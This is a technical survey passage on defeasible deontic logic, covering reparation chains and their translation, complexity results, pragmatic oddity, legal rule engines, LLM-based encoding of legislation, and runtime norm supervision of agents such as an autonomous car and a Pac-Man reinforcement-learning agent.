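Most practical questions meet this condition. In one of Lang's examples, nobody may park downtown at the weekend, and whoever does must pay a fine. The assumptions are the norm w → (¬p ⊗ f) and the facts w and p, and the question is whether Of follows. The norm translates to w → (O¬p ∧ (p → Of)), which gives the same answer. The theorem doesn't cover questions about when a chain follows from something else.

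One half of the proof shows that a chain implies its translation. From a ⊗ b, the detachment axiom yields Oa directly and yields Ob on the assumption ¬a, so ¬a → Ob follows. Anything provable from the translation is therefore also provable from the chain.

For the other half, we replace each chain in a proof with its translation. Every step remains valid. For instance, shortening a ⊗ b ⊗ c to a ⊗ b deletes the last part of a conjunction. Removing the duplicate from a ⊗ b ⊗ a deletes the clause ¬a ∧ ¬b → Oa, which was redundant because Oa is already in the conjunction. The result is a proof in the base logic.

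It follows that most axioms for chains have no effect on which obligations hold. An alternative set of axioms yields the same obligations as long as it includes the detachment axiom and the translations of all its axioms are provable in E. The 2006 rule for merging norms passes this test when stated as an axiom, so joining "return the book" and "if you don't, pay a fine" into a chain creates no new obligations. Joining them only changes the grade of the situation, because paying now counts as a repair. The 2006 equation a ⊗ ¬a ≡ ⊤ fails the test because its translation would make everything obligatory.

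### Why the problem is coNP-complete

Governatori and colleagues had left open whether a program can always decide what follows from chains. For chains used as assumptions, Lang's theorem implies that it can, because testing whether a formula is valid in E is known to be in coNP, meaning that a program can quickly check a proposed counterexample. The translation takes at most quadratic time, so deciding what follows from these chains is also in coNP. This problem is as hard as any in coNP, because it includes deciding whether a propositional formula is always true. It is therefore coNP-complete, and probably no algorithm is fast on every input.

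This doesn't contradict the linear-time result for defeasible deontic logic, whose algorithm solves a more limited problem. Its rules contain only literals, and it applies them only from conditions to conclusions. Suppose that late adults must pay a fine, late children must pay it too, and nobody knows whether a certain late borrower is an adult. In Lang's logic, the borrower must pay because the duty follows in both cases. With n unknown facts, there can be 2ⁿ cases. Defeasible deontic logic doesn't reason by cases, so neither rule applies and it derives no duty to pay.

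### Whether ⊗ can be eliminated

A chain implies its translation, but not the reverse. Lang shows this by replacing every chain in the logic with a contradiction. The axioms all remain true, because chains occur in them only as conditions or on both sides of an implication. If a ⊗ b followed from ordinary obligations, a contradiction would now follow from them too, which is impossible because those obligations are consistent.

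Which chains should imply which others is therefore a separate question. Lang proposes that C should imply C′ whenever every obligation that follows from C′ also follows from C, and calls a logic with this property faithful. The standard axioms fail the test on two chains:

- C is a ⊗ ¬a.
- C′ is a ⊗ ¬a ⊗ b.

Let a be "the gate is shut" and b be "you pay $10". The first chain means "shut the gate; failing that, leave it open". The second adds a payment that can never fall due, since the gate is always either shut or open. Both yield the same obligations, but C doesn't imply C′.

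The counterexample has two worlds, w and v. The gate is shut at both, and you pay only at w, so the sets for a, ¬a and b are {w, v}, ∅ and {w}. Let N(w) contain only {w, v}, and let C(w) contain every sequence that starts with {w, v} and uses no sets except {w, v} and ∅. The closure conditions hold, and a ⊗ ¬a is true at w because C(w) contains ⟨{w, v}, ∅⟩. But a ⊗ ¬a ⊗ b is false, because {w} appears in no sequence. (Lang's published list omits some sequences with duplicates that the conditions require. Adding them doesn't affect the argument.)

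No other translation into ordinary obligations would work either. If a statement about ordinary obligations were equivalent to C′, it would follow from C′, and so also from C, because the two chains yield the same obligations. C would then imply C′, which it does not.

Adding the merging axiom makes C imply C′. Lang left open whether it makes the logic faithful in general, but it seems to, at least if there are no further axioms about O. Once the facts are settled, E lets us derive Ob from a chain only if b is logically equivalent to an element that is in force. Detachment and shortening turn that element into a chain of its own, and we can then use the merging axiom to build C′ one element at a time.

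Lang proves that if we also accept the axiom Oa → ⊗a, which turns every obligation into a one-element chain, then each chain is equivalent to its translation, and the operator is just an abbreviation. Someone who accepts detachment and merging but wants ⊗ to mean something more has to reject this axiom, and it is hard to see what would justify this if all obligations come from norms. Rejecting the merging axiom is more promising, because not every duty that follows a violation compensates for it.

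### Chains and separate rules

Lang's theorem is about logics without exceptions, so it leaves open whether defeasible deontic logic needs chains. Take the restricted room again, where an emergency rule requires the officer to enter and beats the ban. A drafter could write the rest in three ways:

- Chain: ⇒O ¬enter ⊗ leave
- Simple pair: ⇒O ¬enter, and enter ⇒O leave
- Guarded pair: ⇒O ¬enter, and enter, O ¬enter ⇒O leave

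| Facts | Duty to leave: chain | Simple pair | Guarded pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | no |
| enter | yes | yes | yes |
| enter, emergency | no | yes | no |

The simple pair wrongly requires the officer to leave the emergency, because its second rule applies after any entry, even one that wasn't forbidden. The guarded pair always gives the same result as the chain. Its second rule applies if entering is provably forbidden and someone has provably entered, which are exactly the conditions a chain needs to reach its second element. The guarded pair and the chain also fail under the same conditions in Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo's *Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity* (2022), which corrects the faulty definition of "discarded" in the 2021 version of the logic.

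Longer chains work the same way. A chain with n elements becomes n rules, and the rule for element k has 2(k − 1) extra conditions. The translation of a ten-element chain has 90 extra conditions, so chains are more compact, though few real norms have ten layers of repairs. Each new rule must also have the original rule's priorities.

Chains are therefore unnecessary for deriving obligations in the rule logic too. But the guarded pair, unlike a chain, doesn't record that one duty compensates for another. Suppose a driver who causes an accident by speeding must pay for the damage and report the accident, but only the payment compensates for the violation. A drafter can express this difference by writing ¬speed ⊗ pay as a chain and the duty to report as a guarded rule. A compliance checker then treats a driver who pays and reports as having repaired the violation, but not a driver who only reports.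 With two guarded rules, it couldn't distinguish these drivers.

⊗ is a convenient notation for compensation, but a label such as "compensates for rule 1" would preserve the same information. The distinction is also lost if a program merges the rules automatically, since merging would turn the duty to report into a repair.

### The promise and the apology

If you break a promise to meet a friend, the pragmatic oddity is the combined duty to keep the promise and apologise for breaking it. Governatori and colleagues see nothing odd in both duties being in force separately, but nobody could fulfil the combined duty.

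A logic can avoid the oddity by never combining obligations, as E does, but this is too strict. If you must lock the door and must turn off the lights, you must do both. Parent and van der Torre suggested combining obligations only if neither depends on a violation of the other.

Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, turned this suggestion into a condition on proofs, which Governatori and colleagues developed in *A Defeasible Deontic Logic for Pragmatic Oddity*. A proof may conclude O(a ∧ b) if both of these hold:

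1. The lines +∂O a and +∂O b are already in the proof.
2. The line +∂¬a doesn't come before +∂O b, and +∂¬b doesn't come before +∂O a.

With the rule ⇒O keep ⊗ apologise, a proof can derive the duty to apologise only after a step showing that the promise was broken, so it can never combine that duty with the duty to keep the promise. If you also have to pay your rent, a proof can derive that duty before any step about the promise, and O(keep ∧ payRent) follows.

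The condition runs into trouble when two norms require the same apology:

- r1: ⇒O keep ⊗ apologise
- r2: ⇒O apologise

r2 might apply because you insulted the friend last week. A proof then refutes O(keep ∧ apologise) if it records the broken promise before deriving the apology from r2, and proves it if it takes these steps in the opposite order. No single proof does both, but a program's answer depends on the order in which it works. If another rule has the combined obligation as a condition, its conclusion also depends on that order.

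*Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity* replaces the condition with a test that ignores order. A program deletes the fact that you broke the promise, and every rule that could establish it, then recomputes the obligations. If the apology is still due, it does not depend on the broken promise, and the two duties can combine. Here r2 still requires an apology, so O(keep ∧ apologise) holds.

Whether this answer is right depends on what "apologise" stands for. Someone who keeps a promise can still apologise for an insult, but not for breaking the promise. The logic treats the two apologies as one because the rules use the same literal for both, so a drafter who means different apologies should give them different names.

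The test also detects indirect dependence. Suppose breaking the promise upsets your friend, and you must apologise to an upset friend. Deleting the broken promise removes the reason to think your friend is upset, and therefore the obligation to apologise.

The results are more surprising when either of two violations can trigger a duty. Suppose you promised to meet the friend and to bring a book, you did neither, and breaking either promise requires an apology. If we delete the failure to meet, you still owe an apology for the missing book, so "meet and apologise" is obligatory. "Bring the book and apologise" is obligatory for the same reason. "Meet, bring the book and apologise" isn't, because without either violation there is nothing to apologise for. This seems right, since someone who turns up without the book does owe an apology. Under the earlier condition, a single proof could establish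 either pair but not both.

Governatori and colleagues' deletion test doesn't always agree with the existence of a suitably ordered proof, although they claim it does. Suppose a borrower must repay a loan on time and file monthly accounts. One rule forbids late borrowers from filing, and a stronger rule requires them to file. For a late borrower, every proof of the duty to file must use the late repayment, because only the stronger rule can override the ban. The ordered-proof condition therefore never combines "repay on time" with "file accounts". The deletion test does combine them, because deleting the late repayment removes the ban and leaves the original duty to file. The deletion test gives the better answer here, because the borrower must file whether or not the repayment is late.

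There are about 2ⁿ possible combinations of n literals, so a program can't list them all. But Governatori and colleagues show that it can test any one of them in polynomial time.

### Ranking situations by preference

Preference-based logics explain duties that arise from violations without a special connective. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* uses preferences between situations that differ in one respect and are otherwise the same. Its example is a town whose norms include a ban on dogs, a duty to have a fence if there is a dog, and a duty not to have one if there isn't. Other things being equal, these three norms rank the possible situations from best to worst:

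1. No dog and no fence
2. A fence but no dog
3. A dog and a fence
4. A dog but no fence

Under the chain ¬dog ⊗ fence, situation 3 is also better than situation 4, and the fence in situation 3 repairs the violation. The ranking doesn't represent repair. It could equally place a gentle killing above a brutal one, although the gentleness doesn't compensate for the killing. Preferences are therefore a natural way to represent duties that follow a violation without repairing it, while chains are better suited to fines and penalties.

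The philosopher John Horty has argued, with an example about table manners, that exceptions are harder to handle in preference-based logics. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. In the standard semantics, nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds overall. If one of those worlds included asparagus, it would also be among the best worlds with asparagus, where people do eat with their fingers. The best worlds therefore contain no asparagus, so you ought not to be served any. Some repairs avoid this conclusion but lose the general rule against eating with your fingers, a problem known as the drowning effect.

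Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, solves both problems by ranking worlds separately by how normal and how good they are. One world is at least as good as another if every obligation violated in the first is also violated in the second. An obligation doesn't count as violated if a more specific, conflicting obligation overrides it, so eating asparagus with your fingers is as good as eating other food with a fork. To decide whether B is obligatory given A, Parent compares the most normal worlds where A and B are both true with the most normal worlds where A is true and B is false. The obligation holds if the first group contains a world that no world in the second group equals or betters. The general rule against eating with your fingers survives because people aren't normally served asparagus, so both groups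 contain only worlds without it. Nothing forbids asparagus, because eating it with your fingers violates no obligation.

Parent also has to avoid treating duties that arise from violations as exceptions. "If you kill, kill gently" conflicts with "do not kill" and is more specific, but it should not override it. Parent therefore lets a more specific rule override a general one only if someone in the specific situation could still obey the general rule. A person served asparagus can still use a fork, but a person who kills can't obey the ban on killing, so the ban remains in force and the killer violates it. In defeasible deontic logic, by contrast, the drafter's priorities determine which rule takes precedence.

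Parent's language can express "if you enter, you ought to leave", but it can't make one obligation a condition of another. In the restricted room example, Parent's definitions therefore imply that an officer who enters in an emergency ought to leave, the same wrong result that the simple pair of rules gives. To avoid this, the drafter would have to write "if you enter and there is no emergency" and add every later exception to that condition. A chain doesn't need these additions because its obligation to leave takes effect only if the entry was forbidden.

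The approaches also differ over conflicts that no priority settles. Defeasible deontic logic then derives neither obligation, so the person violates neither, whatever they do. In Parent's semantics both obligations can hold, and the person then violates one whatever they do. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* uses rules, like defeasible deontic logic, but accepts an obligation if at least one way of resolving the conflict supports it. The paper argues that a sceptical approach would rule out too many obligations that could reasonably hold.

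## Reasoning engines and the translation of legal text into rules, 2009 to 2026

Using defeasible deontic logic in practice requires a program that computes the conclusions and a set of rules that correctly represents the legal text. Such programs have been available for years, but writing the rules is still slow, and researchers have recently tried using language models to do it.

### SPINdle

SPINdle, which Ho-Pun Lam and Governatori published in 2009, is probably the best-known engine. According to *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), it takes a defeasible theory and returns its literals, each tagged as provable or not provable. The tags also show whether a conclusion is certain or defeasible, and whether it is a fact or an obligation.

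SPINdle doesn't accept variables, so another program has to ground the rules first. The free version available online, 2.2.4, also has no violation operator (⊗). The process checker Regorous and a related system, RuleRS, use SPINdle to apply the rules but handle ⊗ in their own code, which is not public. Anyone who has only the free version must replace each chain with guarded rules, which give the same duties but don't record compensation.

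### Houdini and the encoding in answer set programming

Houdini is a newer engine, written in Java. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) used it in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* to test rules that people had written from Italian law. Their version of the logic includes chains, and a rule can assign a value to a literal, such as the length of a prison sentence.

Their definitions also correct the 2021 version's treatment of unproved violations. If nothing shows that anyone entered the restricted room, the logic now proves that nobody has to leave. However, the paper's informal explanation doesn't match these definitions, because it lets a chain move on when there is no proof that someone fulfilled the first duty, as the 2012 version did.

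Cristani and colleagues also let defeaters counter attacks. In the older logic, defeaters can only attack conclusions, so it stays undecided whether a genetically altered penguin flies. With the change, the defeater "genetically altered penguins might fly" beats the penguin rule, and the general rule about birds proves that the animal flies. This seems too strong a conclusion to draw from "might". The change also means that the same theory can have different conclusions in engines that follow different definitions.

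*An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Governatori, 2024) uses answer set programming (ASP), a kind of logic programming in which a general-purpose solver searches for sets of conclusions that fit a program. Translating each norm directly into an ASP rule would change the results because, under ASP's stable semantics, an unresolved conflict between two norms, as in the rescue ship example, doesn't produce a weak permission.

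Governatori therefore wrote a meta-program, in which the norms are data and a fixed set of ASP rules encodes the proof conditions. The data might include "r2 is a prescriptive rule for entering" and "an emergency is a condition of r2", while the fixed rules define when a rule such as r2 is applicable. The solver then computes the conclusions of defeasible deontic logic.

The ASP version accepts variables, and the drafter gives each one a type, such as "customer" or "order". Types rule out many meaningless instances. If the 100 names in the earlier grounding example refer to 40 customers, 50 orders and 10 suppliers, types cut the instances of a rule about a customer and an order from 10,000 to 2,000, and those of a rule that also mentions a supplier from a million to 20,000.

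### A comparison of engines on the same rules

In 2023 Livio Robaldo and colleagues, including Governatori, compared SPINdle with five other technologies for checking compliance:

- SHACL, a language for stating constraints on data in the web format RDF;
- standard ASP;
- DLV, a system related to ASP;
- PROLEG, a legal reasoner with rules and exceptions;
- Arg2P, which builds arguments and counterarguments.

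Robaldo and colleagues encoded the same licence agreement in each and ran the encodings on artificial datasets of increasing size. The agreement has eight norms about evaluating a product and publishing the results. Four of them override others, and one is compensatory, requiring a licensee who publishes without approval to remove the material. The original agreement allowed 24 hours for this, but they left out all deadlines to keep the comparison simple. The test therefore covers exceptions and repairs, but not the kinds of time-dependent obligation that accounted for most of the work in Regorous.

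SPINdle was the only one of the six without variables. A later paper on an RDF-based logic, *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024), concludes instead from the comparison that few of the engines can read RDF directly and that converting large datasets for the others takes too long. This matters more for organisations whose records are already in RDF than for a contract with a dozen open orders.

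Even this short agreement required a priority that isn't in its text. The licensee must not publish without approval, but a licensee commissioned to carry out an independent evaluation must publish the results. These rules conflict when a licensee has a commission but no approval. Robaldo and colleagues ranked the duty to publish higher, so publishing violates nothing and the licensee need not remove anything. Under the opposite ranking, publishing is a violation and the licensee must remove the material. If neither rule ranks higher, defeasible deontic logic derives neither a duty to publish nor a duty not to publish.

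### LegalRuleML

Each engine has its own input format, so rules written for one are of little direct use to another. LegalRuleML, an XML standard from the standards organisation OASIS, provides a common format. Its main elements correspond closely to defeasible deontic logic:

| In LegalRuleML | In defeasible deontic logic |
|---|---|
| Constitutive statement | A rule with ⇒ |
| Prescriptive statement | A rule with ⇒O |
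| Strength: strict, defeasible or defeater | The type of arrow |
| Suborder list: obligation a, obligation b, obligation c | a ⊗ b ⊗ c |
| Override: r1 over r2 | r1 > r2 |

A suborder list could, for example, require someone to pay a fine, or failing that do community service, or failing that go to prison. LegalRuleML can also link each rule to the article it comes from, which makes it easier to find the rules that an amendment affects. A parser now translates LegalRuleML into input for Governatori's ASP program.

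The standard specifies how to write a chain but not how to reason with it, so programs based on different versions of the logic can derive different duties from the same chain.

Few people seem to have used suborder lists for real legislation. The largest collection of rules in the format, the DAPRECO knowledge base, encodes the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in about 1,000 rules, and none of them is compensatory. Compensations were also rare in the Regorous trial. Legislation often states penalties separately from the duties they enforce, or leaves them to a court, so an encoder who works through one section at a time may never see a duty and its penalty together.

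### Encoding one article

Article 575 of the Italian Criminal Code punishes whoever causes a person's death with at least 21 years in prison. The sentence is life if the killer used poison or acted with premeditation. One of the participants in Cristani and colleagues' study encoded it roughly as follows:

- h1: ⇒O ¬death ⊗ basicPunishment
- h2: basicPunishment ⇒ imprisonment := 21 years
- h3: poison ⇒O ¬death ⊗ lifeImprisonment
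- h4: premeditation ⇒O ¬death ⊗ lifeImprisonment

In the test case, a man called Mario poisons his brother with arsenic after years of abuse. Cristani and colleagues conclude from the rules that Mario must receive a life sentence. The conclusion follows, but the encoding has several problems.

The atom "death" leaves out who caused the death, so a death from natural causes would also violate h1. "CauseDeath" would be better. The published version also spells the basic punishment differently in h1 and h2, and a program would treat the two spellings as unrelated atoms.

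Rule h2 would not work even with the same spelling. Its condition requires the punishment to be a fact, but h1 makes it only an obligation. The rule also turns a minimum of 21 years into a sentence of exactly 21 years.

The encoding also imposes both punishments on Mario, because h1 applies to every killing. Ranking h3 above h1 would not prevent this. Both rules forbid killing, and "basicPunishment" and "lifeImprisonment" are not opposites, so there is no conflict for a priority to resolve. One solution is to add a permissive rule, poison ⇒P ¬basicPunishment, which blocks the basic punishment and leaves the life sentence in force. Premeditation needs a similar rule.

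The encoder also has to choose between a chain and separate rules. With a chain, a compliance checker treats the killing as compensated once the killer has been punished, which is an odd way to describe homicide. The guarded rule "causeDeath, O ¬causeDeath ⇒O basicPunishment" produces the same duty to punish without classifying the punishment as a repair. Neither version shows that the duty to punish falls on the court and not on the killer. Showing this would require labels for the parties like those in FCL.

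### The dispute over penalties

Robaldo and Liga, in *On the interplay between entailments among obligations and their violations*, credit ⊗ with making defeasible deontic logic the only modern deontic logic that directly derives penalties from violations. They criticize combining ⊗ with rule conversion, a principle in some versions of the logic that lets constitutive rules also apply to obligations. For example, if bicycles count as vehicles and John must buy a bicycle, then John must buy a vehicle.

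Robaldo and Liga assume that every effective obligation has a penalty. The law may set a penalty for not buying the bicycle, but they see no suitable penalty for not buying a vehicle, so they conclude that the logic should not derive the second obligation. In their view, constitutive rules should only help to determine whether someone has fulfilled an obligation. For instance, if John has to buy a vehicle, buying a bicycle is enough.

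Their other main example is a duty to pay £100 in cash, which in standard deontic logic implies a duty to pay £100. Suppose that the penalty for not paying in cash is a £10 fee, written payInCash ⊗ fee, and that rule conversion adds the duty to pay:

| What John does | Duty to pay in cash | Derived duty to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pays £100 by card | Violated, fee due | Fulfilled |
| Pays nothing | Violated, fee due | Violated, no penalty attached |

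John owes a single fee in both cases, so the derived duty doesn't multiply penalties. The criticism still has some force, because the derived duty can affect how the situation is graded. If John pays only the fee, the chain counts as repaired but the derived duty does not, so a checker that grades every obligation would report an unrepaired violation.

A defender of ⊗ can reply that chains don't depend on rule conversion. The proof conditions in the 2012 and 2021 versions and in Cristani and colleagues' study don't include it. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, likewise treat whether norms extend to their logical consequences as a separate issue. A drafter could leave out rule conversion, or keep it and have the checker grade only the obligations that the legal text imposes. The second option has the advantage that other rules can still use the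 derived obligations. For example, a rule that anyone who must buy a vehicle must also arrange insurance should apply to John, but it does so only if the logic derives his duty to buy a vehicle.

Constitutive rules in defeasible deontic logic already support the inference Robaldo and Liga want. Given the rule "bicycle ⇒ vehicle" and the fact that John bought a bicycle, the logic proves "vehicle", which fulfils a duty to buy a vehicle.

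Robaldo and Liga's alternative represents obligations in RDF and links each one to its penalty with "has-penalty". The penalty is another obligation that takes effect only when a rule derives that someone has violated the first. If two obligations are equivalent, such as paying £100 and paying the same amount in euros, fulfilling one fulfils both, and violating them incurs only one penalty.

They present the link as the counterpart of ⊗, but they acknowledge in a footnote that ⊗ also expresses compensation, which they set aside. Has-penalty is therefore closer to a guarded rule than to a chain. This suits one of their examples, in which a tenant who doesn't pay the rent must leave the apartment. Under pay ⊗ leave, a tenant who moves out has repaired the violation, although the landlord is still short of a month's rent. With has-penalty or a guarded rule, leaving is a consequence of not paying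 but doesn't compensate for it.

Where the law sets no penalty, Robaldo and Liga add a placeholder, "to be decided", for a judge to fill in later. A reparation chain can include the same placeholder, as in leave ⊗ tbd(leave). This helps identify duties whose enforcement is uncertain. But if every obligation must have a penalty, and every penalty is itself an obligation, the placeholder needs its own placeholder, and so on without end. The system must eventually allow an obligation with no further penalty, an assumption Robaldo and Liga reject in their criticism of rule conversion.

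### How long encoding takes and how far encoders agree

Cristani and colleagues also measured how long people take to encode legal texts. They trained 30 participants, 23 of them jurists, and kept the 14 who completed the practice task accurately. Each encoded seven Italian legal texts of 673 to 2,344 characters. They took an average of 4 seconds per character, or about two hours for a page of 1,800 characters, with a range from 54 minutes to just under three hours.

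At that rate, encoding the Italian Criminal Code would take 485 hours. Finding and encoding test cases and running the tests would bring the total to 2,813 hours.

When five other experts tested the encodings on sample cases, the average error rate was 6%. The rate in practice is probably higher, because the study had excluded the less accurate participants and the same people encoded both the laws and the cases, which made the atoms in the two more likely to match.

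Independent encoders agree much less. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced encoders worked on the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. They agreed on about 50% of terms and 3% of rules, even when different wordings with the same meaning were counted as matches. After they settled on a common vocabulary, agreement on rules rose to 26–53%.

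Some of this disagreement comes from style. Cristani and colleagues told participants to combine an adjective and its noun into one atom, such as "divorced_spouse". Horner and colleagues told language models to keep the two separate, writing "complaint, urgent" instead of "urgentComplaint". With separate atoms, a rule about all complaints automatically covers urgent ones, whereas with a single atom the encoder has to add a rule that an urgent complaint is a complaint.

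### Translation by language models

Horner and colleagues, including Governatori, tested eight language models on part of the complaints section of the Australian telecommunications code, the same section that Regorous had used. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers divided the text into 22 short pieces and gave the models step-by-step instructions with three worked examples.

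For each piece of text, the researchers asked whether the rules covered everything. They then checked every rule on five points, in this order:

1. valid syntax;
2. correct meaning;
3. the right deontic operator;
4. suitable conditions;
5. clear and consistent atom names.

A rule that failed one check automatically failed the later ones. The score for a piece of text was the average share of checks that its rules passed, halved if the rules left something out. Suppose a model writes two rules, one perfect and one that turns a permission into an obligation. The second passes only two of the five checks, so the score is (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7, or 0.35 if the rules leave something out.

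They also compared the output with 52 rules written by experts. In the table below, precision is the share of the model's rules that match an expert's rule in both conditions and conclusion, and recall is the share of the experts' rules that the model reproduced.

| Method | Rules written | Full matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one piece at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
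| GPT-4o, one piece at a time | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all pieces at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o after extra training on 44 other pieces | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |
| R1 chooses the atoms, GPT-4o writes the rules | 44 | 29 | 66% | 56% |

The extra training gave the best balance after one pass through the examples, and further passes made the results worse. A model given all the text at once produced fewer rules because it tended to merge points that needed separate rules.

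These figures partly reflect differences in style. For one clause, the experts wrote three rules, while the models typically wrote six rules that were more detailed, and the extra rules counted as errors. Suppliers must also explain to customers how they prioritise complaints if the customers are unhappy with the timeframe or ask for urgent treatment. The experts encoded only the first condition, so some models lost marks for correctly adding the second. Running both sets of rules on sample cases, as Cristani and colleagues did, would avoid penalising differences in style, since encodings that always give the same answers would get the same score. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

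In the comparison with the experts' rules, the models chose the right deontic operator every time. Their typical errors were:

- Omitting the general rule. A supplier may close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after following certain other clauses. One encoding listed the permissions but left out the ban on closing complaints, without which the permissions have nothing to override.
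- Writing "and" where the text means "or".
- Inventing atoms that have no basis in the text.
- Using different names for the same thing. Where the experts always wrote "resolvable15Days", the models also wrote "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days". The model o4-mini produced 96 atoms, compared with the experts' 69.
- Failing to follow cross-references. A model would write a condition such as "clause 8.2.1(c) complied with", but no rule for that clause ever established it.

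The last two errors are serious for a reasoning engine because a rule never applies if no fact or other rule can establish its condition. The models reused atoms more when shown their earlier ones, but often in the wrong places.

The method also leaves out two central parts of the logic, reparation chains and priorities between rules. The models can't write chains because the instructions allow only one conclusion per rule, and Horner and colleagues left priorities for later work because the text needed few of them. Omitting priorities often does no harm, since a permission suspends a ban even without a priority. But it matters in one of the instructions' worked examples, where one rule forbids certain suppliers to disclose personal information and another requires disclosure when the telecommunications ombudsman requests it. Without a priority, the two obligations cancel each other, and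 the supplier has no duty to answer the ombudsman.

Work in 2026 extended automated translation to other texts and target languages. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) uses AI agents to formalize the GDPR and humans to check the results. In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) used a language model to translate 81 pages of university policies into deontic formulas, then applied fixed rules to generate SHACL constraints from the formulas. The system found 443 rules and classified 86.9% of them correctly as obligations, permissions or prohibitions.

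When Kaewsawee and colleagues gave the system a list of approved terms for the GDPR, it chose the exact term for 11 of 15 rules, compared with 1 of 15 without the list. Providing such a list may reduce inconsistent atoms more than showing a model everything it has written before. On 200 clauses from leases, however, the system recognised almost no permissions, because leases tend to grant them with the phrase "shall be entitled to", and the system treated "shall" as a sign of obligation.

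PolicyKG records when one rule overrides another, which happened 12 times in the university policies, but it doesn't reason with this information. A registrar who waives a course requirement under an explicit exception could therefore still trigger a violation report, unless a defeasible reasoner processes the overrides afterwards.

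## Checking the norms of running agents, 2020 to 2026

Regorous checks the traces of a business process before the process runs. A robot or an automated car rarely has a list of traces to check in advance, so a program has to check its compliance with norms while it runs. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues, in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2023), point out that United Nations regulations already require evidence that an automated driving system complies with local traffic rules. Online monitoring is one way to provide that evidence.

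### The checking cycle

A program that checks and guides a running agent repeats five steps:

1. Observe. It reads the agent's sensors, or the state of a simulation.
2. Turn the observations into facts, such as "enter".
3. Compute the extension to find the obligations in force.
4. Compare the candidate actions with those obligations. One method is to predict each action's effects, add them to the facts and compute the extension again.
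5. Respond. The program can permit the compliant actions, rank the actions if none complies, or report a violation.

Suppose a cleaning robot has entered a restricted room governed by the rule ⇒O ¬enter ⊗ leave ⊗ report. The robot can leave, stay and report to security, or carry on cleaning. Whatever it does, it has violated the ban on entering.

| Action | Predicted facts | Obligations in force | Violated |
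|---|---|---|---|
| Drive out | enter, leave | ¬enter, leave | 1 |
| Stay and report | enter, ¬leave, report | ¬enter, leave, report | 2 |
| Carry on cleaning | enter, ¬leave, ¬report | ¬enter, leave, report | 3 |

Driving out violates the fewest elements of the chain, so the program chooses it. The program has to count the violated elements because driving out and reporting are both sub-ideal.

The chain cannot rank two actions that violate the same elements. If the door has closed and the robot's radio is broken, the robot can stand still or carry on cleaning, and both violate all three elements. A checker that leaves such ties to the robot's own policy will probably let it carry on cleaning, even if standing still would be safer.

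None of the three systems described next ranks actions by their place in a chain, although one uses ⊗ to derive a repair.

### Overtaking in Queensland

Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, checked simulated overtaking manoeuvres by an automated car. Their system judges what the car did and does not choose its actions. Rule 140, which forbids overtaking unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely, becomes:

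- r140: ⇒O ¬overtake
- r140exc: clearView, canOvertakeSafely ⇒P overtake
- Priority: r140exc > r140

The published rules use exceptions and priorities in this way, but they don't use ⊗. They specify when overtaking is illegal, but not what a driver must do after overtaking illegally.

A driving simulator recorded the state of the car and road every 0.05 seconds. Bhuiyan and colleagues stored these records in a database and wrote 694 queries to decide which literals were true. The reasoner Turnip then applied the rules. One manoeuvre lasted 11.1 seconds and produced 222 records. The car overtook legally in 221 of them, but at 5.9 seconds it ignored an approaching vehicle, so the system classified the whole manoeuvre as illegal.

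For the main test, the researchers designed 40 manoeuvres, 16 clearly legal or illegal and 24 borderline. Eight driving instructors and 24 other licensed drivers watched videos of the manoeuvres and made 400 judgements in all. They agreed with the system about 85% of the time on clear cases and 59% on borderline ones. The rates were almost the same when they and the system both had to explain why a manoeuvre was illegal.

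Bhuiyan and colleagues take the 59% agreement as a sign that the borderline cases were in fact borderline, since guessing would produce about 50%. But agreement would also be low if the system had drawn the line between legal and illegal in the wrong place. That line is set by the queries, for example when they calculate a safe distance, and the logic is applied only to the result. Disagreement doesn't prove that the system was wrong, because some participants, including instructors, rejected a manoeuvre because it involved overtaking on the left, even though this was legal.

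### A supervisor for a game-playing agent

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues used the reasoning engine SPINdle to control an agent that plays Pac-Man (*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*). The agent moves through a maze, eats food pellets and avoids two ghosts. After it eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared and it can eat them for extra points. The agent had learned to do this by trial and error before the researchers imposed a norm against eating ghosts.

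Before each move, the supervisor removes the forbidden moves and the agent's learned policy chooses among the rest. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, repeated the test with more games:

| Test | Ghosts eaten per game, unsupervised | Ghosts eaten per game, supervised | Games won, unsupervised | Games won, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
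| 2021, 100 games | 1.70 | 0.00 | 87% | 92% |
| 2022, 1,000 games | 1.74 | 0.04 | 90.9% | 90.7% |

The supervisor prevented nearly all violations without making the agent lose more games. The remaining violations usually occurred when the agent was trapped between two scared ghosts and every move might lead to eating one.

When no move complies, the supervisor scores every move and chooses the one with the highest score. To score a move, it adds the move to the facts as an obligation, such as "O north", and has SPINdle apply the rules. The score is the number of rules that apply minus the number defeated by other rules or by the added fact.

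The 2021 rules contain no reparation chains. In 2022 Neufeld and colleagues added the contrary-to-duty obligation that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They wrote it as a separate rule, eat ⇒O stop. With this rule, the supervisor recommended only standing still in a position where the agent had no compliant move.

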